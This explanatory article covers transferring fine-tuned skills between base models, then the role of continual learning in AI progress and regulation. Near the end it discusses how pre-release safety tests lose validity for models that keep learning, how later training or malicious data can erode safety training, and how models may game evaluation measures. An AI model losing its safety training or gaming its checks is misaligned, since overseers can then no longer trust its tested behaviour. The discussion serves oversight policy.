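If the architecture hasn't changed, a developer can simply add the old weight change to the new base model, much as in task arithmetic. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, write this as

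$$m_t' \approx m_t+\Delta_s$$

where $m_t$ is the new base model, $m_t'$ is its fine-tuned version and $\Delta_s$ is the old weight change. They tried it on two versions of Meta's Llama with 8 billion weights. The weight change came from Llama 3.0 Instruct, which Meta had fine-tuned to follow instructions.

| Test | Llama 3.0 Instruct | Llama 3.1 base | Llama 3.1 base + old change | Llama 3.1 Instruct |
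|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 76.6 | 36.4 | 83.3 | 80.5 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 31.5 | 21.9 | 32.6 | 31.3 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 81.1 | 56.6 | 79.8 | 86.5 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 28.8 | 19.3 | 29.9 | 50.3 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 64.9 | 66.8 | 65.1 | 72.9 |

The new base model could follow instructions without further training, and it beat Meta's own fine-tuned version on two of these tests. But except on instruction following, it scored within about a point of Llama 3.0 Instruct, the old model the weight change came from. Adding the weight change carried over the old fine-tuning but brought few of the improvements a firm would want from a newer model. Most of Llama 3.1 Instruct's advantage on competition mathematics seems to have come from better fine-tuning, because adding its weight change to the old base model raised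 the score from 17.3 to 44.7.

The method is more useful when the new model lacks the skill. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct on Turkish, which raised its score on a Turkish knowledge test from 30.8 to 43.2. Adding the resulting weight change to Llama 3.1 Instruct raised that model's score from 27.7 to 43.2. In Sinhala, the same method slightly lowered the new model's score, from 33.0 to 32.3, because the new model was already better than the fine-tuned old one.

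To find out when the method fails, the researchers took five snapshots of the OLMo 2 model at different points in pretraining and fine-tuned each on the same mathematics problems. The last two snapshots came from a second stage of pretraining on better data. Adding the weight change from the fourth snapshot's fine-tuning to the fifth snapshot raised the fifth's score on school mathematics from 65.5 to 77.1, slightly above the 75.5 from fine-tuning it directly. Adding the first snapshot's change instead cut the score to 19.6. The method worked best between snapshots close enough to lie in the same basin.

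### Reordering the units first

Two base models trained separately may contain similar units in different orders. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues, 2025) extends the reordering method of *Git Re-Basin* to transformers, the architecture of nearly all language models. Attention layers make this harder because they divide their units into groups called heads, and mixing units from different heads changes what the network computes.

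The researchers' program first pairs each head in the old model with one in the new model. To compare heads, it uses their singular values, which measure how strongly a table of weights stretches its inputs in different directions. These values don't depend on the order of the units. The program then matches units within each pair of heads. It applies the resulting reordering, $\pi$, to the weight change before adding it:

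$$m_t'=m_t+\alpha\,\pi(\Delta_s)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. The program has to find $\pi$ only once for each pair of base models, and can then use it for any number of skills.

In tests with two image models trained on different data, reordering mainly prevented harm. The new model initially read 46.0% of house numbers correctly. Adding the old weight change directly lowered this by 22.0 percentage points, while adding the reordered change raised it by 3.6. The largest gain was on satellite pictures, where accuracy rose 5.0 points from 49.0%. The fine-tuned old model scored above 95% on both tasks, so reordering transferred only about a tenth of the skill at best. Two networks trained on different data probably don't have exact counterparts for all their units, and no reordering can correct that. Using ten labelled pictures per category to tune the strength of the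 change in each layer increased the two gains to about 10 points each.

Mapping weights between different architectures is harder still. Chen and colleagues implemented a published method, LoRASuite, to move film-tagging adapters from Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini. The new model scored 26.3% without an adapter and 8.9% with the converted one.

### Retraining from the old adapter

An old adapter that works badly on a new model can still be a good starting point for training. When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the OLMo snapshot whose score had dropped to 19.6, it reached 78.6, three points higher than the same snapshot fine-tuned without the addition. Xu and colleagues start training from a mixture of the old adapter and the base model's own weight change, and at first penalise large moves away from that mixture. Their method reached the required accuracy up to 8.9 times as fast as the alternatives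 they tested.

Dinh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GRAFT*, instead translate the new model's numbers into ones that the old adapter can read. They ran the same text through Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, a related model that also handles images, and recorded what reached each layer. They then found the table $M$ that best converts one set of numbers into the other:

$$M=\arg\min_M\ \sum_i\left\lVert Mx_i^{\text{new}}-x_i^{\text{old}}\right\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert M\rVert^2$$

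The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps the entries of $M$ from growing too large. The adapter's correction becomes $B(AMx)$. In the accountant example, $M$ would swap the two entries back. The researchers keep $M$ fixed while they train $A$ and $B$ on the new task and then multiply $A$ by $M$ to get an ordinary adapter.

On ten text tasks, adapters that started this way averaged 83.3%, compared with 82.2% for adapters trained from scratch for just as long. The translation accounted for 0.66 points in one set of runs that tested it separately. There was little room for improvement, because the adapters trained from scratch already scored above 90% on four tasks. The experiment measured how useful an old adapter is as a head start on a related task. It didn't test how well a skill survives the move, since none of the old adapters had learned the same task. The method requires two models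 that have matching layers and divide text into the same tokens.

### Distilling the old model into the new one

Distillation avoids having to match weights, because the new model learns from the old one's answers. The main difficulty is finding questions to ask once the original data is gone. In Trans-LoRA, a method that Dinh and colleagues describe, a model writes synthetic questions and a second program selects those that resemble the original task.

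Chen and colleagues tested several sources of questions for this transfer on phones, where an adapter learns from private data that never leaves the device. In the film-tagging task, the old model, with its personal adapter, reads each film description and gives a probability for each of 15 tags. The phone stores these probabilities, unloads the old model, and trains an adapter for the new one to match them. The two models can have different vocabularies because the method compares tags instead of tokens. The probabilities for 128 films take up 3.8 kilobytes, whereas an adapter for the smallest model in the study takes up 35 megabytes.

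The table shows average accuracy for the 19 people after the move from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B. The old model had scored 58.9%.

| How the new adapter learned | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No personal training | 46.7% |
| Distillation on descriptions the new model wrote | 56.7% |
| The same, with Trans-LoRA's selection | 56.8% |
| Distillation on public descriptions | 58.0% |
| Distillation on the person's own films, without their tags | 59.5% |
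| Retraining on the person's films and tags | 61.2% |

Distillation preserved nearly all of the skill even when the phone had kept none of the person's films. Trans-LoRA's selection made almost no difference here. When the researchers used an old model without the personal adapter as the teacher, the score was only 43.9%, so the skill came from the adapter. On one phone, distillation on the person's own films took 38 minutes and used 20% of the battery.

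The student also learns the old model's mistakes, whereas retraining on the original tags corrects more of them. Other skills were harder to move. 128 stored reviews were too few for predicting product ratings, and retraining on the original headlines still worked better for writing headlines. A firm also has to distil its accountant while it can still run the old model, and the provider may have already withdrawn that model.

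### Turning an adapter into a document

A written document works even with a model the firm can reach only through another company's service. *From LoRA to Language* (Dintakurthy Swadha, Shekar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI agent could write such a document by watching what an adapter does. The test used ALFWorld, a text game in which a model carries out household tasks such as finding a mug, heating it and putting it on a shelf. The base model, Qwen2.5-7B, won 25.4% of 134 test games. With an adapter trained on 1,477 expert games, it won 81.3%.

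The agent was Claude Haiku 5.5. It could play practice games with the base model and with the adapted one, find the first step where they acted differently, and ask both what they would do in a given situation. It then wrote instructions of up to about 800 words for the base model. Its score was how often the base model, with the draft instructions in its context, chose the same action as the adapted model in about 500 situations. It never saw whether a game had been won.

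Over six sessions, the documents raised the base model's success rate to an average of 58.1%, which recovers 58% of the adapter's gain:

$$\frac{58.1-25.4}{81.3-25.4}\approx 0.58$$

The sessions ranged from 42% to 72%. A second version used a stronger writer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which received the number of practice games each draft won and could revise the draft over five rounds. Its documents averaged 65.3%, equivalent to 71% of the gain.

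Comparison runs suggest that much of this didn't come from the adapter. The second version did just as well without an adapter, recovering 75% of the gain. In the first version, an agent that studied an adapter for a different task still recovered 48%. Claude can probably work out good household strategy by watching the base model fail. It did need to watch a model play, because agents given only the task description and the game results wrote documents that made the base model worse.

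The adapter mattered more when nobody could guess what it had learned. One adapter converted commands for the software tool Docker into configuration files with arbitrary naming conventions. Documents written from it produced an exact match 21.2% of the time, while documents written from the wrong adapter never did. The finance director's $2,000 limit is similarly hard to guess, since nothing in accounting implies that exact figure.

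A small model may not follow an arbitrary rule even when it is given a document that states the rule. Dintakurthy Swadha and colleagues trained two household adapters, each with a pointless habit, such as checking the inventory just before the winning move. The agent's document stated the habit correctly in 10 of 12 sessions. But given these documents, the base model both won and followed the habit in only 0.5% of games for one habit and 5.3% for the other.

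### The same document on other models

The researchers gave one of the documents from a single session, unchanged, to two models that can't load the adapter. Llama-3.1-8B's success rate rose from 5.2% to 54.5%, and Qwen3.5-4B's from 2.2% to 66.4%. Both gained more than the original model did, partly because they had been losing most games by typing invalid commands, which any reasonable instructions would fix. Putting three expert games in the context instead raised their success rates only to 26.9% and 39.6%, although the games worked better than the document on the original model.

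The document and the adapter also succeed on different games. The table shows success rates on the original model, using documents from the five-round version.

| Type of game | Base model | Adapter | Document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object and place it | 50% | 100% | 84% |
| Clean an object | 16% | 100% | 69% |
| Heat an object | 39% | 100% | 75% |
| Cool an object | 19% | 100% | 54% |
| Examine an object under a light | 6% | 56% | 64% |
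| Find two objects | 24% | 0% | 35% |

With the adapter, the model carried out fixed sequences of steps perfectly but lost every game with two objects, including the kind the base model had sometimes won. A written reminder to go back for the second object is easy to follow. Combining the adapter with written guidance can help if the text is short. A 148-word document raised the adapted model's success rate from 81.3% to 85.8%, but an 847-word one lowered it to 71.6%, probably because the adapter had been trained without such text in the context.

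### Turning documents into adapters and back

A firm could instead keep the document as its master copy and make a new adapter from it for each base model. The conversion network from *Parametric Skills* can make these adapters. Zhao and colleagues trained it on about 100,000 documents, first to preserve their content and then to use them in tasks.

Converting the document into an adapter helped most when a model had trouble following instructions. On household games, Qwen3.5-4B succeeded 26.6% of the time with no document, 24.5% with one in its context and 90.2% with an adapter made from it. But the same model improved greatly with the document that Claude wrote, so the way a document is written may be part of the problem. Gains on the broader test of agents were small.

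Documents are also easier to combine than adapters. On tasks requiring several skills, joining the documents and converting the result into one adapter scored 50.9, while converting each document separately and averaging the adapters scored 44.3. The firm would still need a new conversion network for each new base model.

How an adapter was trained affects whether someone can recover the documents it learned from. Dintakurthy Swadha and colleagues trained adapters to recite 41 public documents word for word. A small writing adapter that had never seen these documents recovered 90% to 93% of their instructions from the largest of these adapters. Other adapters learned only from answers that a model gave with the document in its context. They provided about half of the document's benefit, but the same method recovered only 1% to 2% of the instructions. A company that trains an adapter to recite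 a confidential manual may therefore reveal the manual's contents by releasing the adapter.

### What a firm should keep

The table compares what a firm could save for the day when a new base model arrives.

| What the firm keeps | Which models can use it | How much of the skill survives | How easily people can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter or weight change | The original base model, and sometimes a close relative | All of it on the original, often much less elsewhere | Only by testing what it does |
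| Written document | Any model that can read and follow it | 58% to 71% of the gain in household games | Easily |
| Old model and past inputs | Any model the firm can train | Nearly all in film tagging, including mistakes | The inputs are readable, but the old model's judgement isn't |
| Past inputs with correct answers | Any model the firm can train | Usually the most, and training can correct old mistakes | One record at a time |

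The AI accountant's skill at spotting fraudulent invoices is probably closer to the fixed sequences, on which the household adapter did better than any document, so the firm would do better to keep the invoices and the verdicts on them. People can read each of ten thousand invoices, but they can't easily tell what a model will learn from them.

Keeping the data also means keeping a record of what customers and staff did. The results with film tags suggest that the firm could compromise by deleting the verdicts, keeping the invoices, and using the old accountant as the teacher when a new model arrives. This compromise protects less than it seems to, because attackers can sometimes work out from an adapter whether a particular record was in its training data, as Chen and colleagues note.

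## What shared learning would change about the pace of AI progress and its oversight

The fifty AI accountants all do one job for one firm. Dwarkesh Patel has argued for a much larger version, in which copies of one model work in every occupation and pool what they learn. In June 2025, he wrote that such a model might quickly become a superintelligence, even without further improvements to its algorithms (Patel, 2025). Other writers expect pooled experience to bring diminishing returns, or think that AI can advance without learning at work. The dispute also matters to regulators, because many safety tests rest on the assumption that a model stops changing once its developer releases it.

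### One model in every job

Patel thinks employees are valuable mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and improve with practice. His video editors became good by noticing many small things about what his audience liked. If a model could learn this way, its copies could also combine their lessons, which human editors can't do. One AI would be "basically learning how to do every single job in the world". At the time, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn office work on the job as well as a person does.

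The argument holds only if lessons from thousands of jobs can go into one set of weights without damaging each other, which is still hard with even twenty facts. The model would also have to surpass its teachers. A model as good as the average worker in every occupation would be extremely useful, but it would be a worse surgeon than the best surgeons. The phone-packing robots did outperform the people who operated them, though only after thousands of attempts at one task.

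This kind of learning might also require a lot of computing. In a reply to Patel, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that a human brain does perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and expected AI training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon. One such run would equal about 3,300 lifetimes. If a model could learn as much as a person from each experience, with as little computing as a brain, existing chips would make it vastly superhuman almost at once. Greenblatt concluded that models will either learn less than people from each experience or need more computing than a brain. If they need much more, pooling the lessons of every job could be slow.

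*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes a model called Agent-2 that never finishes training. Its developer updates its weights every day, using data generated by the previous day's version. But the training consists largely of synthetic data, practice tasks and recordings of paid workers, and the company at first keeps Agent-2 to itself. Progress is rapid in the scenario because Agent-2 works as an AI researcher and triples the pace at which the company improves its algorithms. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's writers, told Patel that experience from real jobs would make up a growing share of such daily training.

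### Twice the chips and four times the output

Copying alone could speed up growth, even if the copies learned nothing at work. Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Train once, deploy many*, written for the research group Epoch AI, start from the fact that a developer can divide its computing between training a model and running it. Within limits, a better-trained model needs less computing to produce the same output. If $T$ is the computing spent on training and $I$ the computing spent on running copies, output is

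$$f(T,I)=k\,I\,T^{c}$$

where $k$ is a constant and $c$ measures how much training can substitute for running. Their earlier work suggests that $c$ is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. Twice as many copies produce twice the output. Doubling the training as well makes each copy twice as productive, so twice the computing yields four times the output. With $c=0.5$ it would yield 2.8 times. A firm that hires twice as many human accountants can't make them all more productive by paying for one person's education.

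Growth would accelerate if AIs could make their own chips. In the simplest version, half of the chips train models and the other half run copies that produce more chips:

$$\frac{dK}{dt}=\tfrac12 K\,T,\qquad \frac{dT}{dt}=\tfrac12 K$$

If the number of chips, $K$, and $T$ both start at 1, the first doubling of $K$ takes 1.05 units of time, and the next three take 0.65, 0.43 and 0.30. Erdil and Besiroglu call this a toy model. In it, chips never wear out, nothing else limits production, and all output goes into more chips. They also expect the exchange between training and running to work only over a few factors of ten.

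The effect would be stronger if copies learned while they worked, because some of the computing used to run them would also train them. The size of the gain would depend on how often the copies encountered something new.

### What the next thousand consultants learn

Patel questioned the strong claim six months after making it. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) suggested that the first 1,000 AI consultants would each learn a great deal from their work, and the next 1,000 would learn less. He doubted that the millionth would see anything very important that all the others had missed.

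A simple model shows the effect. Suppose a job has $L=1{,}000$ lessons and each instance learns one of them at random. The expected number of different lessons that $n$ instances find is

$$L\left[1-\left(1-\frac1L\right)^{n}\right]$$

If all lessons were equally common, the first 1,000 instances would find about 632 of them, and the next 1,000 would add only about 232. Real lessons vary in how common they are, so the right-hand column of the table assumes that 100 common lessons account for 90% of what instances encounter and 900 rare ones account for the other 10%.

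| Instances | Lessons found, all equally common | Lessons found, 900 of them rare |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 69 |
| 1,000 | 632 | 195 |
| 5,000 | 993 | 484 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 704 |
| 50,000 | 1,000 | 997 |

When many lessons are rare, extra instances keep adding new ones for much longer, but those lessons are needed less often. After 1,000 instances, the pool in the right-hand column contains fewer than a fifth of the lessons, yet these cover 91% of the situations that the next instance will meet. With 10,000 instances, coverage would rise to 97%. Whether the last few per cent justify the effort depends on the job. For an accountant, they might include a kind of fraud that could ruin the firm. In scientific research, one rare observation can matter more than all the common ones.

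Patel guessed that the gains might follow a power law, in which doubling the number of instances always removes the same fraction of the remaining errors. The phone-packing fleet roughly fits this pattern up to 64 robots, although those robots were also collecting more attempts at a single task.

He also expected the ability to arrive gradually. An early version would work badly, and human-level learning on the job might take another five to ten years. He mentioned Beren Millidge's suggestion that specialised agents might learn on the job and send what they learned to a central model, which would distil it in batches, much as Upstage did with its twelve specialists.

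### Training the next generation instead

Models may not need to learn on the job. People forget most of what they experience and eventually die, but human knowledge still accumulates because each generation teaches the next. AI developers could do the same by collecting the work records of a million copies and training the next model on them. Grok 4.5, for example, was trained partly on Cursor's data about how developers and agents work.

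Transformer quotes two writers who think continual learning is less important than Patel does. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects larger systems to produce something indistinguishable from human learning without a special method. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks models at roughly current levels would transform the world even without continual learning. Greenblatt similarly expects AIs to make up for learning slowly by training on far more data than a person ever sees and then sharing the result with every copy.

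The records have to contain something that the model didn't already know. If a model $p_\theta$ trains on a large, unselected sample of its own writing, the average update is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)\big]=\sum_x \nabla_\theta\,p_\theta(x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

The probabilities of all possible texts add up to 1, so making some texts more likely makes others less likely, and over a full sample of a model's own output these changes cancel out. New information has to come from outside, such as the finance director's corrections or a program that fails its test. Selecting only the best attempts also helps, but a model that judges its own attempts may keep its mistakes and train its successor on them.

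This approach is slower. If a developer releases a new model every six months and training takes two, a lesson takes between two and eight months to reach users, compared with five hours for Composer at its fastest. It also doesn't help much with knowledge that only one workplace needs. Patel describes a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the same dinner replied that it would be easy to train a model to do this. But each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and Patel thought a new training programme for every such task wouldn't be worth building. Notes and examples in the model's context might be enough for some of them.

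### Evidence that would settle it

A developer could test these views by keeping the base model and training method fixed and changing only the number of copies at work. If Patel's strong claim is right, performance should keep rising beyond the level of the best people, and lessons from one occupation should help in others. If returns diminish quickly, performance should level off after the first few thousand copies. The developer could then train a later model on the same records. If it did as well on its first day as the model that had been learning all along, continual learning would have saved time but added no ability.

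The published experiments are much too small to show how shared learning would change the pace of AI progress. The largest fleet had 96 robots and trained a separate policy for each task. Cursor has not reported how the gains from live updates changed with the number of users.

Patel has meanwhile shortened his forecast for a different reason, the use of AI to do AI research. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AIs to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. One piece of evidence for the new forecast is the evaluator METR's conclusion that Anthropic was making progress on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year before, probably mostly because of its use of AI.

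Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still holds his earlier view of what current models lack, pointing out that GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but can't be his video editor. He argues that AI research, like mathematics, has many results that a program can check, such as how well a model predicts unseen text. In his view, AIs that are good at this narrow kind of work could compress progress like that from GPT-3 to GPT-6 into one year, and general abilities would follow. Cindy Wu objected that most of the difficulty lies in choosing measures that a model can't game. Patel replied that useful measures already exist, including how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game.

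On this account, learning on the job would be more a result of faster progress than a cause of it. Kokotajlo had said much the same in reply to the June 2025 essay. That December, Patel still found it "super implausible" that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn would discover how to build that ability, but his new forecast depends on something close to this happening.

Someone can accept the argument for increasing returns and still expect a later date. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil, who helped write the argument, puts the chance of an intelligence explosion producing AIs better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

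### Competition between developers

If models learn mainly from use, the developer with the best model could extend its lead. It would attract more users with harder work, and their feedback would improve the model again. Patel predicts this in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, although in December 2025 he had expected no runaway lead. He wrote then that rivals would soon work out how the leader's system learned, and that earlier advantages of this kind, such as data from chatbot users, had done little to reduce competition.

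The size of the lead would depend on how much the rare lessons are worth. In the simple model above, when all lessons are equally common, a leader with 5,000 instances finds 993 of them and a rival with 2,500 finds 918. When most lessons are rare, the leader finds 484 and the rival 318, so the leader has 52% more. But the leader's lessons cover 94% of new situations and the rival's cover 92%, so many customers wouldn't notice the difference.

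Switching costs may protect developers better. Today a programmer can start a project with one company's model and finish it with another's. A model that had spent months learning how a firm works would be much harder to replace, and its developer could charge more. Patel expects firms to anticipate this, so developers might offer discounts to customers who let models train on their work and deny their best models to those who refuse. A firm that kept its own records of the work and the corrections could switch more easily.

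Patel also predicts earlier releases. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it to the public in June. If models learned mainly from use, waiting those four months would give an advantage to any competitor that released sooner. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, a fictional company gains more by using its best model for research than by selling it. Developers' choices will probably depend on which kind of experience improves their models faster, and on how much risk they accept by releasing a model before testing it thoroughly.

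### Testing a model that changes every day

A safety test provides evidence about the specific weights that were tested. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of learning after release is the loss of certification, because benchmark results, security reviews and outside approvals all refer to one fixed set of weights. It proposes a way for a model to keep learning without changing the file that its developer released. The approvals could then still formally apply to that file, but a model that has learned something behaves differently, so the old test results may still be out of date. The computer scientist Yejin Choi warned at Davos in January 2026 that earlier safety tests may no longer be valid for models that keep learning.

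Later training can also make a model less safe, as it did in the *LiT* experiments. In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) warn that a model could lose its safety training by accident, or that malicious users could feed it harmful data. They recommend monitoring models after release and adding rules for model providers and for systems built on the models. They would still keep tests before release, and they note that much depends on how developers implement continual learning. If models learn only between generations, developers can still run a full set of tests on each new one.

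Patel concludes that governments shouldn't fix safety rules around the moment of release. If they want evaluations, he would prefer monthly or quarterly inspections of each developer. That would be less arbitrary than a single test, but a model updated every five hours would go through about 440 versions in a quarter. Inspectors would have to examine the version running that day, the developer's automatic tests and its procedure for withdrawing a bad version. Private versions would add to the work. Patel counts fewer than five prominent AI minds today, and expects them to become more varied as they learn from different experiences.

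European rules already allow for models that change. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which interpret the EU's AI Act, a model's life cycle begins with its main pretraining run, and any further training by its provider, before or after release, counts as part of the same model. Providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce serious risks continuously. The Commission suggests combining ongoing measures with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions. Patel's criticism therefore applies much less to these rules than to rules built around a single test before release.

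The guidelines don't specify how long the intervals should be, or whether one of a thousand small updates counts as a key decision. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. One rule in the Act does suit gradual learning. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations in total, and providers below that level must keep counting after release. A model that started at 8 × 10²⁴ operations and used 10²² a day on updates would reach that threshold after 200 days.

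The rules are weaker when a different company does the later training. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that this company becomes the provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, and even then its duties cover only the modification. For DeepSeek-V3, a third would be about 930,000 GPU-hours, which a firm fine-tuning the model continuously on eight GPUs would take 13 years to reach. Yet Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reports that some institutions have used far less compute than that to change open models' capabilities quickly and substantially. A company making only light changes to another company's model could therefore release several new versions a day without becoming the provider of a new model under this test.
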